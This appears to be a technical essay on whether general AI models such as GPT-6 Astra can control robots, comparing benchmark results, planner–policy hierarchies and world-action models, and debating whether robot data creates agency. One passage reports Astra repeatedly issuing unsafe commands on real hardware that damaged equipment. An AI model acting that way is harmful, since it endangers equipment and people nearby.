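Astra pauses for seconds before each movement, according to Williams, and is far too large to run on a robot. The pauses were much longer in the Galbot Team's tests, described in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), where 30 seconds of simulated walking took 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each. The calls took nearly three hours in total, and the simulator had to keep stopping during that time. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra used about 23 million tokens per attempt.

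Testing on real robots also reveals mistakes that have no consequences in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues halted their hardware tests after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Only one of the 33 trials they kept fully succeeded. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 40% success on real robots, with reliable results only for basic picking and placing.

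Progress since then has been fast. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots, running each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that Astra's average success was 19.6%, and that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reached 41.2%. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot and unfold a T-shirt in that test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many benchmarks into one index, which on 23 November ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of every dedicated robot model. But the best general model fully completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks on one set of real robots, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

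Roboticists disagree about whether large models will take over robotics. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubted that Astra would take over, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. A robot would probably still need a small model on board in case its internet connection failed. This is mainly an argument about engineering, since a useful robot might need a small, fast model even if agency does not require robot data.

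### Robot data in Astra's training

It is not publicly known whether Astra trained on robot trajectories. OpenAI employs roboticists, and shortly after the release one of them had Astra paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that Astra's pretraining included material related to RoboDojo. They also note that a model fine-tuned to turn robot observations into actions would count as a VLA. If OpenAI fine-tuned Astra this way, its success would be evidence about VLAs at a much larger scale.

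Playground compared robot control with coding across 21 language models and found a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two. This indirect evidence fits the idea that skill learned from software carries over to robots, but the correlation could also arise because better models tend to be better at most things.

The newest models do not fit the pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points above what its coding results predicted, which on Playground's scale multiplies its odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes laboratories have begun to fine-tune their models for robots, but acknowledges that public results cannot show the cause.

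The better evidence about models without robot data comes from Anthropic, which tested general chat models that it describes as having no robotics training. On a good run, a model could write and download its own tools, then slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze or put a plate on a stove. The best model scored 0.389 on Anthropic's composite measure and the weakest scored 0.115. None could control a humanoid without a pretrained policy. Some physical control evidently doesn't require training on robot trajectories, but because the models succeeded only on good runs, their control is much less reliable than a trained policy's.

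### Gemini Robotics 2 divides the work

Google's Gemini Robotics 2 uses separate models for planning and movement. Its embodied reasoning model, ER 2, receives live video and the user's request. Engineers register a VLA as a tool, as they would a web search or a navigation program. ER 2 calls the VLA to carry out a step, monitors the result, then continues, retries or does something else. It can plan the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids most of the pauses that make Astra impractical.

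This arrangement has the same basic structure as SayCan, but SayCan's planner could easily miss a failure. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can assign a video frame to one of five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing. It identifies when an event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. Monitoring is therefore useful but imperfect, since a one-second error is enough to overfill a cup.

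Google tested ER 2 with a real VLA, a simulated one and a person operating the robot remotely, and it outperformed its predecessor in all three cases. The planner does not depend on how the movement is produced, so the same request could lead to the same steps whether a neural network or a person controls the arm.

### Which part is the agent

Both models can adapt to disturbances, but on different timescales. Suppose a user asks this system to put the mugs away. If someone nudges a mug while the gripper is closing, the VLA may follow it without help. If someone carries the mug to another room, the VLA may keep reaching for the empty table, and ER 2 has to detect that the mug is gone and choose a new step.

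The wider goal exists mostly in the planner. In the usual hierarchical design, as Kadam and Parsa describe it, the planner receives the instruction and the history of observations, while the movement model receives only the current observation and the planner's message. A VLA instructed to "pick up the mug" might represent the mug's location internally, and interpretability studies have partly found such representations, but its input would not indicate that the mug was going to the dishwasher.

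The Galbot Team let π0.5 propose actions and had Astra approve or replace them. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the movement steps, and the pair succeeded in 48% of attempts at ten RoboDojo tasks. Astra alone succeeded in 26%, and π0.5 alone in about 16%, as calculated from its published results for the same mix of tasks. On a tower-building task scored from 0 to 100, Astra scored 12 alone, π0.5 about 38, and the two together 64. With robot hands, Astra changed only 12% of the steps but raised the average score from 44 to 62.

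So a model that makes few of the movements can still have a large effect on the outcome. But the exact figures depend heavily on the interface. For example, at copying a sorting sequence, Astra alone scored 0 in Galbot's five attempts and 59 in the 50 attempts by Zhang and colleagues.

HomeBody, a system developed at Caltech and Stanford, does not use a VLA. It connects Astra to a spatial memory and a library of reusable movement skills, according to 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026). When asked for medicine that was out of view, the humanoid robot used stored images to find the right drawer, took the medicine out and handed it over. The demonstrations were slow, but keeping track of the goal over several minutes evidently did not require a VLA.

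This is a reason to treat agency in these systems as a property of the whole loop, where the planner controls most of what happens over minutes and the action model controls what happens within a second or two. On that view, robot data can improve a system's agency by helping its actions succeed, even if its ability to pursue a goal came from elsewhere.

### Why physical data might be different

A robot trajectory records each command and what followed it. In causal inference terms, the command is an intervention and the camera records its effect. Most web text only describes such events afterwards, and the writers leave out whatever they thought was obvious. A cookery book, for example, explains how to crack an egg but doesn't record how hard the cook pressed or what happened each time the cook pressed too hard.

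Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, makes a related argument in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025). Video contains far more physical detail than text, yet models trained to predict video have not matched the reasoning of language models. Levine's explanation is that text is a product of human thought, so a model that learns to predict it partly copies the results of human learning. He compares such a model to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows of the world, and argues that it has not acquired the human ability to learn from experience.

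This argument supports learning from a robot's own experience more than learning from demonstrations. A person who steers an arm to a cup has already recognised the cup, chosen a grip and planned a route. The recording shows the result of that thinking, much as a written sentence does. Levine's point about video also means that training on physically detailed data may not produce anything like agency.

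In *Sporks of AGI* (2025), Levine argues against relying on substitutes for real robot data, such as simulation and video of people. The title compares them to a spork, which does the work of both a spoon and a fork, but neither very well. To use video of people, for example, engineers have to decide how a human hand corresponds to a gripper. A powerful model may also learn to distinguish the substitute data from real robot data instead of transferring what it learned. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to real robot experience. Kareer and colleagues' results fit this quite well, since human video helped π0.5 only after the model had been pretrained on varied robot data.

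Astra's failures also give Levine's position some support. Zhou and colleagues built a set of simulated tasks that are easy to understand but require exact angles, combined movement and rotation, and some prediction of each movement's effect. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts on these tasks, compared with 76.0% on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark. It often seemed to identify the required arrangement but failed to find a feasible way to produce it. Cameras without depth measurements and a coarse set of commands could explain some of the failures in these evaluations, so the evaluations do not isolate the effect of lacking physical experience.

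All of this concerns competence, but a system can be clumsy and still pursue an outcome, as a person does when learning to use chopsticks. To show that robot data is a separate route to agency, defenders of that view would also need evidence that training on it teaches a model to choose actions for their effects, not just to carry them out.

### Demonstrations as more material to predict

The opposing argument draws on *Simulators* (2022), in which the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a model trained only to predict text is best understood as a simulator. It can produce the words of a character who wants revenge, just as a physics program can produce a falling ball, without wanting anything itself. A policy trained by imitation would then be a simulator of the people who operated the robots, and would reach for the can because an operator would have.

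*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what various "cameras" would record, where a camera is any process that turns part of the world into data. On this view, a robot's sensors and control signals are another camera. Adding their data gives the model something new to predict, but it is still a predictor.

Feedback from a robot's actions doesn't make robot data a separate route to agency, because engineers can create the same kind of feedback without robot data by connecting a model's output to something that acts. A robot policy's predictions move an arm, and the policy then has to deal with the result. A language model that writes a command and runs it on a computer also has to deal with the result.

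A predictor is also not necessarily passive. If the recordings show operators retrying after a failed grasp, an accurate predictor will retry as well. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the danger that a predictor will reproduce the behaviour of capable agents. The argument shows that demonstrations need not create a new aim, but it leaves open whether imitating purposeful behaviour well enough would involve representing purposes.

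### Learning from results on a computer

Language models have meanwhile become much better at long tasks through work on computers. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Astra's training included reinforcement learning, according to the OpenAI system card. Software suits this kind of training because a program can run many attempts at once, check the results and restore the starting state. In RECAP, by contrast, people had to judge each attempt and reset the scene.

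The most relevant digital evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to plan. Astra therefore learned, during the task and without a body, a model of what its actions do, and adapted its behaviour accordingly. But the games pause until the player moves, whereas a robot grasping a slippery object must respond within a fraction of a second.

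General models can also apply this kind of learning to robots. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write a program to make two simulated hands play the piano. After each attempt, Astra received a list of the keys that had sounded and revised its code. The program scored 0.902 out of 1 for accuracy on a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" after 33 attempts, compared with 0.886 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It scored only 0.599 on an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne after 150 attempts.

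Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a benchmark based on the same idea. A model practises each task in five simulated episodes, then attempts it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

The table compares four kinds of training by the features that matter for agency.

| Training | Consequences in the data | Feedback on the model's own attempts | Typical horizon | Selection for results |
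|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | described by writers, with much left out | none | one document | indirect, through what people choose to write and publish |
| Imitating robot demonstrations | recorded after each command, but usually absent from the loss | none | about a second per prediction, in episodes of up to about 20 minutes | indirect, through which episodes engineers keep |
| Outcome training on robots | recorded, and used to judge actions or attempts | physical, slow, often judged by people | seconds to minutes | direct |
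| Outcome training on software and tools | recorded as test results, error messages and changed screens | digital, fast, often checked by a program | minutes to hours | direct |

These features differ more between imitation and outcome training than between robot and software data, and robot data is used in both kinds of training. Outcome training selects behaviour for its effects, whether on robots or in software. Robots add physical contact, noise and an environment that keeps changing while the model computes, while software allows longer tasks and far more attempts. Projects such as Magma and D2E combine robot and software data or transfer between them, but they do not yet show which contributes more to agency.

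### World-action models as a test case

If the problem with imitation is that the objective ignores consequences, an obvious remedy is to include them. World-action models predict future observations together with actions. DreamZero, for example, generates video and movement jointly. For a current view o, an instruction ℓ, an action a and a later view o′, the model learns a joint probability that it can break down in two ways:

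p(a, o′ | o, ℓ) = p(a | o, ℓ) × p(o′ | o, a, ℓ)

p(a, o′ | o, ℓ) = p(o′ | o, ℓ) × p(a | o, o′, ℓ)

In the first approach, the model picks an action as a VLA would and then predicts its effect. In the second, it predicts a future view and then finds the action that leads to it. The second looks more like pursuing a goal, because the predicted view guides the movement, but that view is only what usually came next in the recordings.

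A model can predict the consequences of actions without using those predictions to choose between them. Suppose operators picked up a glass from the side in 80% of recordings and from above in 20%, and the glass stayed upright 60% of the time with the side grip and 95% of the time with the grip from above. A perfect world-action model learns all four numbers. If it samples actions at the same rates as in the data, it still uses the side grip 80% of the time, and the glass stays upright in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67% of attempts. A program that used the same model to compare the two results would always choose the grip from above and reach 95%.

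Even the 95% may be too high. If operators gripped from above only when they could tell the glass was dry, the model would attribute success to the grip when it was partly due to the glass being dry. Ortega and colleagues illustrated this problem with the two boxes. It matters less for simple effects, such as how far a command moves the gripper, than for effects that depend on something the operator knew and the camera did not show. A robot's own varied attempts would help separate the effect of the grip from that of the dry glass, because the robot's choices would not depend on what an operator knew.

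Results so far do not show that predicting observations produces a different kind of policy. OpenWAM-α did better than π0.5 on RoboDojo, both in simulation and on real robots, where it succeeded 24.4% of the time compared with 12.8% for π0.5. But DM0.5 beat OpenWAM-α in simulation, and three other entries with "WAM" in their names scored below 4%. The Galbot Team found that on ten tasks in the RoboLab simulator, DreamZero succeeded 34% of the time, π0.5 36% and Astra 98%. World-action models also did no better than VLAs when Jiang and colleagues changed which object the instruction named.

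Cosmos Policy predicts actions, future observations, and values, which estimate how well things will turn out. A program can use these predictions to compare several possible movements before the robot makes any of them. The robot would then be choosing actions for their expected effects, and the choice would come from the comparison that engineers added to the predictor.
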